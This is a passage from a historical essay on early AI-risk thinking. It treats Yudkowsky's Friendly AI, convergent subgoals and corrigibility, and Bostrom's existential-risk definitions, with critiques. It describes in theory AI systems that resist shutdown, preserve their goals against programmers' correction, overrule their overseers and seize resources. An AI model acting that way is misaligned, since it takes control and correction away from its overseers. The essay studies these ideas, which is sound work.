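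Yudkowsky also still thought that scientists should share everything. He later admitted that he had not yet read about the Manhattan Project, where Leo Szilard had pressed Enrico Fermi to keep results secret. The rival history by Beard and Bronson traces the subject to the atomic scientists, but Yudkowsky had been working on AI safety for some time before he learned much from them.

The larger change came in late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 proposals and asked what the machines would have done. By then he had a clearer idea of how a powerful machine pursues a goal, and of how few possible goals would leave people alive. He concluded that his plan, so far as it was definite enough to do anything, would have killed everyone. Until then, Yudkowsky writes, he had carefully weighed the risk of a fundamental mistake without feeling that it could happen. He had argued that if his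 project slowed down for safety, a more careless one would win. Now he saw that even the best available project would save nobody if it was not good enough. He decided that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

Yudkowsky intended to build a general AI, but admitted he could not yet do so and was trying to find out what he was missing. He could think of nobody else in that position. The admission was awkward because people in his field who said they were ready to write code could hope for money and respect. He still wanted to see greater intelligence, and on 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like other organisations to try to enhance human intelligence. He offered them his ideas if anyone would spend at least a hundred million dollars a year on it.

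Yudkowsky is the best example so far of the order that Beard and Torres propose, since he loved the prospect of superintelligence for years before he feared it. His fear developed between 2000 and 2002, a little later than their account suggests. Thinking about the benefits did not by itself reveal the harm. He had thought about little else since 1996, but he noticed the harm only when he tried to write down, in technical detail, what goals the machine should have.

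### Goals and subgoals

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that helps people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. This ruled out many obvious safeguards, because any method that depends on the machine staying fairly stupid or believing something false will fail when the machine gets smarter. He also assumed, to be safe, that nobody could restrain it by force. If it could rewrite its own program, it could remove any restriction that conflicted with its goals, so safety depended on what those goals were.

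Yudkowsky spent much of the book arguing that people should not expect an AI to resemble a person. Evolution gave humans selfishness and a taste for revenge because these helped our ancestors to reproduce. A machine would have neither unless somebody put them there, so it would not rebel out of resentment toward its makers. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the subject, uses the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of hostile AI, but Yudkowsky was worried about a failure that could happen without hostility.

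Yudkowsky called a goal that a mind values for its own sake a supergoal. A mind values a subgoal only as a step towards another goal. You want to get into the car to drive to work, and you want to drive to work to earn money. In a well-designed mind, the value of a subgoal is the value of the goal above it multiplied by the chance that the subgoal leads to it. In one of his examples, a goal is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 12.29. If the goal loses its value, so does the event, just as you have no reason to get into the car on a day when you can work from home.

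In his example of failure, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the AI turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone, including the person who asked. The next year Bostrom used much the same example in his paper on existential risk.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the programmers have made the proof the machine's only supergoal, worth 100 points. The machine has a 98 per cent chance of finding a proof with its existing computers, and would have a 99 per cent chance if it converted the solar system into more computers. Conversion therefore adds one point to the expected score. The machine assigns no value to people, so harm to them subtracts nothing, and it converts the solar system.

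Now suppose that the supergoal is to benefit people, and the proof is a subgoal worth 100 points because somebody wants it. Converting the solar system into computers would kill that person, making the proof worthless, and would also destroy everything the machine valued about the other six billion people alive in 2001. The machine therefore uses the computers it already has.

Yudkowsky called the programmers' mistake in the first case "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thought that people who worried about controlling AI were often tempted to make subtler versions of it. They wanted to give the machine a simple, absolute command because conditions seemed to leave loopholes. Yudkowsky replied that such a command left out the context. The programmers who wanted the proof also wanted somebody to be alive to read it, but they had not conveyed this to the machine.

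A machine with the right supergoal could still make the same error if it did not predict far enough ahead. As a precaution, it could check how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and analyze the plan much more thoroughly if the amount was large.

The example generalises because some subgoals help with nearly any supergoal. Whatever a machine's goal is, the machine will usually achieve more of it by being more capable, having more resources and continuing to exist. Yudkowsky called these convergent subgoals. He allowed for exceptions. A machine whose goal is to do one thing once has no use for survival afterwards, and a machine whose goal is to shut itself down will not resist shutdown. Omohundro (2008) reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of economic choice. He argued that even a robot with a harmless purpose would, without special precautions, resist being turned off,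 copy itself onto other machines and take resources regardless of anyone's safety.

In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about convergent subgoals. He wrote that they were not "a killer problem" because they could not override a Friendly supergoal. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that people would object, and that designers prone to mistakes of this kind would see many harmless ones in the laboratory first.

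### Keeping the goals open to correction

Nobody could expect to get an AI's supergoal right at the first attempt, so programmers would need to be able to correct it. But a machine will normally try to keep its current goals, because if they change it will stop working toward them. It would therefore treat a programmer who tried to correct its goals as an obstacle. Yudkowsky listed the preservation of current goals among the convergent subgoals that designers had to avoid.

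He proposed that the machine should treat its goals as an estimate of Friendliness, which would be something outside itself that it was trying to learn about. It would treat what the programmers said as evidence. Because the machine would want its goals to be accurate, it would have no wish to protect the current version. It would also consider where its goals had come from, and it should discard any part that resulted from a typing error, since the programmers would not have wanted a typing error to determine its goals.

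Suppose the machine is 90 per cent sure that a plan is Friendly, and a programmer objects. It believes that programmers object to 5 per cent of Friendly plans and 95 per cent of unfriendly ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the plan is Friendly is now:

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32

At 32 per cent the machine has a good reason of its own to stop, and nobody has to force it.

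But if the machine began 99.9 per cent sure, the same objection would only lower this to 98 per cent, and it would probably carry on. So the method works only while the machine is uncertain and judges its programmers' reliability realistically. If it is confidently wrong, it will dismiss the objection. Yudkowsky's ideal machine makes this problem worse, because it would act well even if all its programmers were mistaken, and so must sometimes overrule them. An observer could not easily tell whether it did so because it was wiser or because it was broken.

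In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky considered regulation and relinquishment harmful and support for selected projects helpful. Alex_Altair's summary of the chapter, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, gives two of the reasons. AI is the only dangerous technology that can have a conscience, and a Friendly AI could help people deal with the others. But faster computers would make it easier to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, and would help far less with making it Friendly. Friendly AI was therefore in a race with computer hardware, which improved every year.

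### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky had still not said exactly what the machine should aim for. His quick summary was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he knew that a machine would not understand this as a person does. In 2004 he proposed an answer, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The first AI would study human beings, work out what they would want under better conditions, and act on that rather than on a moral code written by its programmers.

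He described the target as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. The machine would act only where those improved wishes agreed, and it would take more agreement to make it act than to stop it.

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a case where this would work well. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. An AI that knew the accident figures could work out what everyone would want if they knew the figures too, and the dispute would disappear.

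Other disputes might remain. Suppose one group thinks everyone should be free to become posthuman, and another thinks human beings should stay as they are. Some of them may be wrong about the consequences, but others may know all the facts and still disagree. If the AI does nothing in such cases, the people who like things as they are get their way. The result also depends on how the programmers define a person's better self, so they still have to make some of the moral choices they hoped to avoid.

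Yudkowsky intended the proposal to keep a few programmers from deciding the future for everyone and to give people less reason to fight over who built the machine. He also hoped it would leave room for moral progress, since an AI that enforced the best ideas of an earlier century would have enforced some terrible ones.

He had reservations from the start. The paper described what he wanted but not how to calculate it, and he joked that he expected it to be out of date within weeks. He worried that humanity's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be horrible, and considered letting one person look at the result and veto it. He soon came to think that he had mixed up the question of how to specify the first AI's goals with the question of what sort of future would be pleasant to live in, and readers much preferred to argue about the second.

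### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky presented the case to a wider academic readership in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He began with the danger that people would decide too early that they understood AI. In particular, he warned against what he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because the machine would also need a motive to build them. People make the same mistake when they conclude that a superintelligence will cure every disease, or kill everyone, just because it would be able to.

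The argument for danger therefore has to be about motives. Yudkowsky held that minds could have an enormous variety of goals and that only a few of these include human welfare. A powerful machine with almost any other goal would have a use for the material we are made of, even though it neither hated nor loved us. Programmers would have to deliberately give the machine one of the few safe goals, and he thought that AI researchers understood their own work too poorly to do so.

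He also withdrew some of the reassurance he had given in 2001. Suppose that programmers train a machine to make people happy by showing it thousands of photographs of smiling faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it may get far more by covering the planet with tiny pictures of smiles. The programmers would not have seen this mistake in a harmless form first, because the machine would have passed every test while it was weak.

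How much warning they would get depends on how fast the machine improves. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with the Chicago reactor of 1942, in which each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one further atom to split (about 1.0006). He suggested that self-improvement in AI might have a similar threshold. If a machine starts with 1,000 improvements and each leads on average to 1.0006 more, there are about 400,000 improvements in each round after 10,000 rounds. With an average of 0.9994, there are only two or three. The two machines would look almost identical at first, and a small advance in design could turn the second into the first.

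This is a good reason not to assume that progress will stay slow because it starts slowly. But it gives no reason to think that AI would ever cross the threshold, or stay above it as improvements got harder to find, which Robin Hanson had doubted in 1998.

### Objections from AI researchers

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had welcomed *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on the subject he had read in years, and later served as the institute's director of research. But he did not accept the institute's central claim. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* he agreed that advanced AI might threaten human existence, but said that the institute went far beyond this. He had never found a clear logical argument for its position, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. Readers had to assemble the argument themselves.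 This was a fair criticism of an organisation devoted to clear reasoning, although the 2008 chapter contained the main steps.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI to be Friendly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he pointed out that a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and would first require a formal definition of Friendliness. When a reader, Samantha Atkins, asked whether humans could ever be certain that a design was safe, Yudkowsky answered that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of the goal and a proof that the program would pursue that goal and keep it while modifying itself, provided the computer chips worked correctly. Such a proof would rule out programming errors and drifting goals, but it would not help if the statement described the wrong goal.

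Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made the most practical objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so if a small group insisted on solving it first, somebody else would build the AI before them and their work would make no difference. An AI launched by somebody else "kills you just the same", he wrote, so he wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

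Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not add Friendliness later, because choosing what to do is most of what an AI does. Research on Friendliness was therefore research on AI that ruled out unstable designs. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing it was a good place to be. He did not object to making someone else's design safe, provided that nobody switched it on in the meantime.

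The disagreement depends on how much safety a team loses by hurrying. Suppose that every rival project would be fatal. A careful team has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first and a 90 per cent chance that its machine is safe, which gives humanity a 9 per cent chance of a good outcome. If the team hurries, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and perhaps a 30 per cent chance that its machine is safe, so the overall chance rises to 15 per cent. On these figures Legg is right. But if safety is very hard to achieve, a hurried machine may have only a 1 per cent chance of being safe, and the overall chance falls to 0.5 per cent. Hurrying improves the odds only if the hurried machine is more than 18 per cent likely to be safe. Neither side had any way to measure this. Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, thought that the argument for cutting corners to beat a more reckless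 rival could be valid, but that people were likely to use it in a biased way.

Legg's complaint about working without a design has held up fairly well. In 2001 Yudkowsky described a machine with an explicit network of goals, and said that rewards able to overturn a whole system of thought were a feature of human brains and neural networks. The powerful systems built later were neural networks trained partly with rewards, so much of his detailed design does not apply to them. The argument about convergent subgoals has held up better because it requires only that a machine have goals, regardless of how it got them.

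Yudkowsky's record is a further reason for caution. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critique, grants that he developed many of the first arguments about AI risk and has perhaps thought about it longer than anyone, but argues that he made dramatic predictions with too much confidence at each stage of his career. The essays of 2008 support both points. In them he describes his own errors more harshly than most people would, but he is as sure after changing his mind as he was before.

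### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In January 2013 the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after selling its old name and annual conference to Singularity University. Later that year it published a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how quickly AI could improve itself. It is still a private research non-profit in Berkeley, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

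The institute has changed its policy as well as its name. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the institute now wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. For this one technology, Yudkowsky is asking for roughly what Bill Joy asked for in 2000. He now has to answer objections he used to make himself, that governments could not enforce such an agreement and that the people who ignored it would develop the technology first.

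## Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk

While Yudkowsky was working on the safety of a single technology, Nick Bostrom was listing every way humanity might lose its future. He presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001 and published the list in *Existential Risks* in March 2002, when he was at Yale. Bostrom (2002) thanked Robert Freitas, Robin Hanson and John Leslie for comments and Bill Joy for discussions.

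Beard and Torres date the unified field from this paper, although most of the dangers in it had already been described in print. Bostrom relied on Drexler and Freitas for nanotechnology, Yudkowsky for badly programmed machines, and Leslie's book for several other ways to go extinct. He complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He added a definition to determine which dangers belonged together and a set of policies for dealing with them.

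### The definition

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly they would harm each person. He called a risk terminal if it would kill its victims or cripple them permanently, and endurable if they could recover from it or at least find ways to live with it.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Your car is stolen | A fatal car crash |
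| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, it could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit but would not be existential.

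Bostrom's definition depends on whether the damage is permanent, which is hard to know in advance. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes for the study of such risks in Oxford and Cambridge, doubt that anyone can tell which damage would be permanent. They point out that forecasters struggle to predict national income even a year ahead, so they can hardly say which catastrophes would change the course of history for good. This is a strong reason not to neglect disasters that look survivable, but permanence still matters, because a disaster is worse if humanity never recovers from it.

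Bostrom also used "risk" in a subjective sense. He counted the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk because of the early worry about igniting the atmosphere, even though that turned out to be impossible. People have to decide using what they know at the time. On this view, a calculation can remove a risk without changing anything in the world, which is how we treat most dangers. In a later paper he gave the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether it holds a hungry lion.

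### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes and took some of their names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

- A bang is extinction in a fairly sudden disaster, such as the release of replicators that eat the living world.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but people never become posthuman. A world government might use surveillance and mind control to stop technological progress for good.
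- In a shriek, a posthuman world comes about, but it is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. The first person to have her brain copied into a computer might make herself more and more intelligent, take over, and prevent anyone else from following her.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value.

Bostrom argued that minds running on computers could evolve much faster than people do, because they could copy themselves almost at once. If one group spends a little of its income on music and friendship and grows by 9 per cent a year, while an initially equal group spends everything on growth and grows by 10 per cent, the second is about 9,000 times as large after 1,000 years. Without secure property rights, it might also take what the first group has left. Bostrom thought that perhaps only a single authority, such as a world government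 or a friendly superintelligence, could prevent this, for instance by taxing those who spent everything on growth.

The argument assumes that the things we value are a handicap, which may not be true. Bostrom conceded that play presumably evolved in humans because it was useful, but he argued that nothing guarantees such things will stay useful.

The classes overlap. A badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it sustains a poor sort of posthuman world. A nuclear war might cause extinction or leave survivors who never rebuild because their ancestors had used up the easily extracted coal and oil.

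Whether an outcome is a shriek also depends on what counts as desirable. Many people alive today would like to become posthuman themselves. Bostrom left open whether a good future has to include them. If it does, he noted, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because most of them would be dead.

### The ranking of bangs

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion:

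1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. An engineered disease
6. An accident with nanotechnology
7. Something nobody has foreseen
8. A physics experiment that goes wrong
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom put nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to build than a defence against one. He thought there would probably be a period when attackers had the technology and nobody could stop them. Like Joy, he expected nanotechnology to be hard to control. He also thought states might start an arms race in which each side would do best by striking first.

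This case depends on four steps, and each could fail. The replicators have to be possible, somebody has to build them before the defences are ready, somebody has to want to kill everyone, and the attack has to work. Bostrom gave no probabilities for these steps, but if each has an even chance given the ones before it, the risk is 1 in 16. Many scientists doubted that the replicators were possible. With nuclear weapons, which already existed, only the later steps were in doubt.

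The third entry comes from Bostrom's argument that future civilisations may run huge numbers of simulations of their ancestors. If they do, most minds like ours are simulated, and whoever runs our simulation could turn it off. He thought it would be dishonest to leave this out until somebody refuted the argument. But to rank it above engineered disease, he needed a view on how often those who run simulations shut them down, and nobody has evidence about that.

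Asteroid impacts are the best documented of the natural risks. By the paper's figures, an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, and it would probably take a larger one to cause extinction. Ranking natural risks near the bottom of the list is reasonable because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. But Bostrom cautioned that people can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, so our record of survival may make nature look safer than it is.

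### The estimate of 25 per cent

Bostrom thought it "would be misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He combined two approaches, adding up separate probability estimates for each disaster and arguing indirectly from general facts about the world.

One of the indirect arguments starts from the fact that we have seen no sign of aliens. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. We are already past it if it is the origin of life, but we are probably doomed if it is surviving advanced technology. Finding life that had arisen independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the origin of life is easy. But nobody has found any, and Bostrom accepted that for now we can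 learn little about our chances from this argument. He had also concluded that the doomsday argument does not apply to our actual situation.

None of the indirect arguments produces a number, so Bostrom's 25 per cent is, as he said, a personal judgement. He also set no time limit on it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. That comes to 9.5 per cent over a century and passes 25 per cent after about 290 years, so someone who accepted the assumption could agree with Bostrom's figure over a long enough period. By 2013 he was giving estimates for a set period, and described 10 to 20 per cent for the present century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question.

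Bostrom's fallback position is easier to defend. He wrote that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were about 1 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the probability over several centuries is much lower.

### Why trial and error fails

People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and chemical plants largely by changing the rules after disasters. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks because either nobody would be left to learn or the survivors could never undo the damage. People would have to foresee a danger that had never occurred and pay to prevent it. He doubted that our institutions or our sense of fear were adequate for this.

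Incentives are also a problem. Suppose a defence against an existential risk costs $10 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of 100 countries. The world would gain a net $90 billion, but no country has a reason to pay for the defence alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Future generations would gain too, but they can't contribute. Economists call such a benefit a global public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it.

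Bostrom's claim about trial and error is true of the final disaster but not of everything that leads up to it. In a footnote he allowed that smaller asteroid impacts help us to estimate the danger from larger ones. An outbreak that kills thousands can also show where a much worse one would spread. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study lesser catastrophes because these show where societies are vulnerable. People can therefore learn from small failures that come before a large one and resemble it. Bostrom's argument is strongest for a replicator or a superintelligence, because the first serious failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

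Foresight has a similar weakness, because people who act before any disaster has happened get little evidence about whether they acted well. Bostrom admitted in his later paper that attempts at foresight by imperfect institutions "can easily backfire".

### Differential technological development

Bill Joy had wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom thought this was probably impossible for any feasible technology with large commercial potential, unless it needed rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a small leak does little damage, but a single breach of a ban on replicators could be fatal.

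Bostrom thought people had more influence over when technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. In biotechnology, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible.

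Suppose a weapon will exist in ten years and the defence against it in twenty, and that in each year between them there is a 3 per cent chance of a fatal attack. The total risk is 26 per cent. Developing the defence five years sooner cuts it to 14 per cent, and so does delaying the weapon by five years. If both arrive five years sooner, the gap is still ten years and the risk is unchanged. Bostrom therefore regarded research that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, except when countries he considered responsible did it, since it would then add to their lead.

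Bostrom's argument against bans is also a problem for his own proposal. If one breach is fatal, delaying a weapon for ten years still requires a ban that nobody breaks for ten years, though that is easier than a permanent ban. He accepted this requirement for nanotechnology, where he wanted strict control of assemblers until a defence was ready.

It is also not always clear which work is protective. The Australian scientists who accidentally made a deadly mousepox virus were trying to control pests. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could tell, years or decades ahead, which future technologies will be riskier. They also ask why adjusting the speed of many interlinked technologies worldwide should be easier than prohibiting a few.

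Cremer and Kemp reject the assumption that progress is more or less unstoppable. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned such weather modification for hostile purposes and seems to have curtailed further research. Cremer and Kemp also cite early industrial Britain, where water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines. They argue that factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in cities, where there were plenty of desperate workers.

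The weather example is weaker than it looks, because states may readily give up a weapon that never gave them much advantage. Some scholars hold that military and economic competition will almost certainly lead somebody to build any technology that does give an advantage. The steam engine is better evidence that social conditions affect which technology people adopt. But if people can redirect technology, they can also change the order in which technologies arrive, so the example supports both a ban and Bostrom's proposal. The two are compatible, and Freitas had asked in a single paper for both a moratorium on replicators and research on defences.

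Cremer and Kemp also argue that researchers on existential risk are often willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology but unwilling to stop or delay artificial intelligence. They suspect this is less because AI is impossible to control than because these researchers want it, since it is central to the future they hope for.

Bostrom became more cautious about particular sequences of technological development. In 2013 he wrote that some technologies might be fatal to any civilisation that acquired them before it had enough insight and coordination, but that the problem of minimising existential risk had no known solution.

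### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had in the 1990s. He thought a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology so much that the period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences would be short. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. But he allowed that it might be a great help if it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human brains into computers.

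Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster whenever it comes, and that nanotechnology carries the same risk if it comes first but only a 5 per cent risk if a safe superintelligence already exists to help. The chance of surviving both is then 76 per cent (0.80 × 0.95) if superintelligence comes first and 64 per cent (0.80 × 0.80) if nanotechnology does.

The weak premise is that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it comes. Bostrom wrote that people would have to face this danger at some point "no matter what", but they might be better prepared if it came later. If hurrying raises the risk from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance of surviving both superintelligence and nanotechnology falls to 57 per cent, and letting nanotechnology come first would have been better. With these figures, hurrying makes sense only if it keeps the risk from superintelligence below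 about 33 per cent.

### Pre-emptive force

Bostrom also considered what to do if some countries refused to cooperate. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler. Dangerous replicators will clearly be much easier to make than a defence, designs for them may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Most countries agree to strict controls and monitoring, but a few refuse. Bostrom argued that the others should first try persuasion and pressure. If that fails, they should use force, but no more than necessary, and perhaps compensate the people of the country they attack.

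Bostrom argued that a government which went ahead without adequate controls would be committing an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. If the facts were exactly as he described, this would be difficult to reject, because few people think a country's sovereignty includes the right to risk everyone else's extinction.

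Real governments would not know the facts so well. Suppose a government thinks a rival's programme has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an existential disaster, and that attacking it has a 5 per cent chance of starting an equally bad nuclear war. An attack seems justified, but if the true danger from the programme is 3 per cent, the attack increases the risk. Under the same rule, two hostile states with similar programmes could each regard the other as the aggressor, and each would have a reason to strike first. Bostrom feared this kind of instability from nanotechnology.

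Cremer and Kemp think that such recommendations could help to bring about the dystopias they are meant to prevent. They make the same complaint about a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered fitting everyone with cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anyone about to destroy civilisation. Bostrom had already warned in 2013 that people could use speculative risks as an excuse for self-serving aggression and oppressive security services, and that a system able to monitor everyone would itself create serious existential risks. But he offered no way for outsiders to tell sincere uses of the argument from self-serving ones.

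### Maxipok and "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom summed up his advice in a rule he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where any outcome without an existential disaster counts as okay. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Extinction is possible whatever we do, so under maximin we should all do whatever would be best if extinction were coming anyway, such as partying.

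Under maxipok, all okay outcomes count equally, so a policy with an 80 per cent chance of a mediocre future ranks above one with a 79 per cent chance of a wonderful future. Bostrom called maxipok only a rule of thumb. It is a good one if avoiding disaster matters much more than any other difference between outcomes, and he tried to show the following year that it does.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the energy of each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Therefore:

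(10¹³ × 10⁴²) ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster prevents 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If minds cannot run on computers and each star instead supports ten billion biological humans, the delay still prevents more than ten trillion lives a second.

This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and no policy is likely to bring colonisation forward by more than a few decades. Suppose that the usable future lasts a billion years and that we have a 75 per cent chance of reaching it. Raising that chance to 76 per cent is worth as much as avoiding a delay of about 13 million years. Arriving ten years sooner, by contrast, adds one part in 100 million to the total, so it is not worth an extra risk of even one in 100 million.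 (Later writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of extinction, as the online entry *astronomical waste* explains, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

This reasoning depends on utilitarian or nearly utilitarian assumptions. They are that future lives will be worth living, that creating a happy person is as good as giving the same happiness to someone who already exists, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. If people instead value future benefits 1 per cent less for each year of delay, the same improvement in our chances is worth a delay of only about sixteen months.

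The result also changes if we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live until humans colonize space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom thought extinction would then be a problem comparable to world poverty and disease, very important but not enough to outweigh everything else.

But suppose that people now alive could live for an enormously long time if the right technology came soon enough. With a population of six billion, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 60 million lives on average. About 55 million people die every year, so if the technology would have prevented all those deaths, a delay of about thirteen months loses as many lives. This assumption overstates the harm of delay, but nobody who takes this view would wait 13 million years. Bostrom agreed that such a person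 would have to balance speed against safety, whereas an ordinary utilitarian should always choose safety.

### Does the definition depend on transhumanism?

A crunch is a disaster by definition, even if nobody dies in it. Suppose one policy carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance that people safely become posthuman. A second policy carries no chance of extinction, an 89 per cent chance that people safely become posthuman, and an 11 per cent chance that humanity stays as it is, healthy and at peace, for as long as the Earth is habitable. Under maxipok, the first policy is better because it makes a posthuman future more likely. Most people who are not transhumanists would surely choose the second.

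Cremer and Kemp's main objection is that a small group should not choose, on behalf of everyone, which risks are worth taking. They argue that Bostrom's approach combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and the view that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men, and another survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They do not say that an unpopular view must be false.

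Critics also think that the definition leaves humanity no safe choice. If humanity develops the technology, it may destroy itself, and if it doesn't, that counts as an existential disaster too. Bostrom himself wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil. This conclusion follows mainly from how he defined a crunch, rather than from evidence about the world.

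One reply is that Bostrom's values are in his four classes and not in the definition, which refers only to humanity's "potential". Someone who thinks that our potential lies in justice or virtue could use the same definition and draw up a different list. Cremer and Kemp answer that leaving "potential" undefined is worse, because researchers then bring in their own values without saying so, whereas Bostrom showed his openly.

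The 2013 restatement deals with part of the objection. Bostrom wrote of the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and replaced the four classes with extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Stagnation now means never reaching technological maturity, which is close to the maximum achievable economic productivity and control over nature, rather than failing to become posthuman. A note adds that a civilisation need not use all its technologies as long as it could. People who were able to become posthuman and declined would therefore not have stagnated, although Bostrom might still say that they had wasted most of what was possible. It would still count as a catastrophe if humanity never gained the ability, even if people were contented.

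He also gave reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on transhumanism or utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams thought of the human future as a shared project that we owe some loyalty, which includes the search for knowledge and for a more just society. People may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Extinction would also frustrate strong wishes that most people have. And if it is wrong to kill a whole people, it is presumably wrong to kill all of humanity.

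Someone who adds up future lives can place a high value on reducing extinction risk without expecting posthumans or space travel. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. But reasons like hers do not make extinction trillions of times worse than other disasters, nor do they support the idea that peaceful stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction.

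Bostrom's best argument for counting permanent stagnation as an existential risk is that we may be wrong about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we understand more. Permanent stagnation would close many of them. This should persuade some people who have no wish to become posthuman. However, the argument is only against losing options permanently. Developing some technology might cause such a loss, but pausing its development for a century or two would not.

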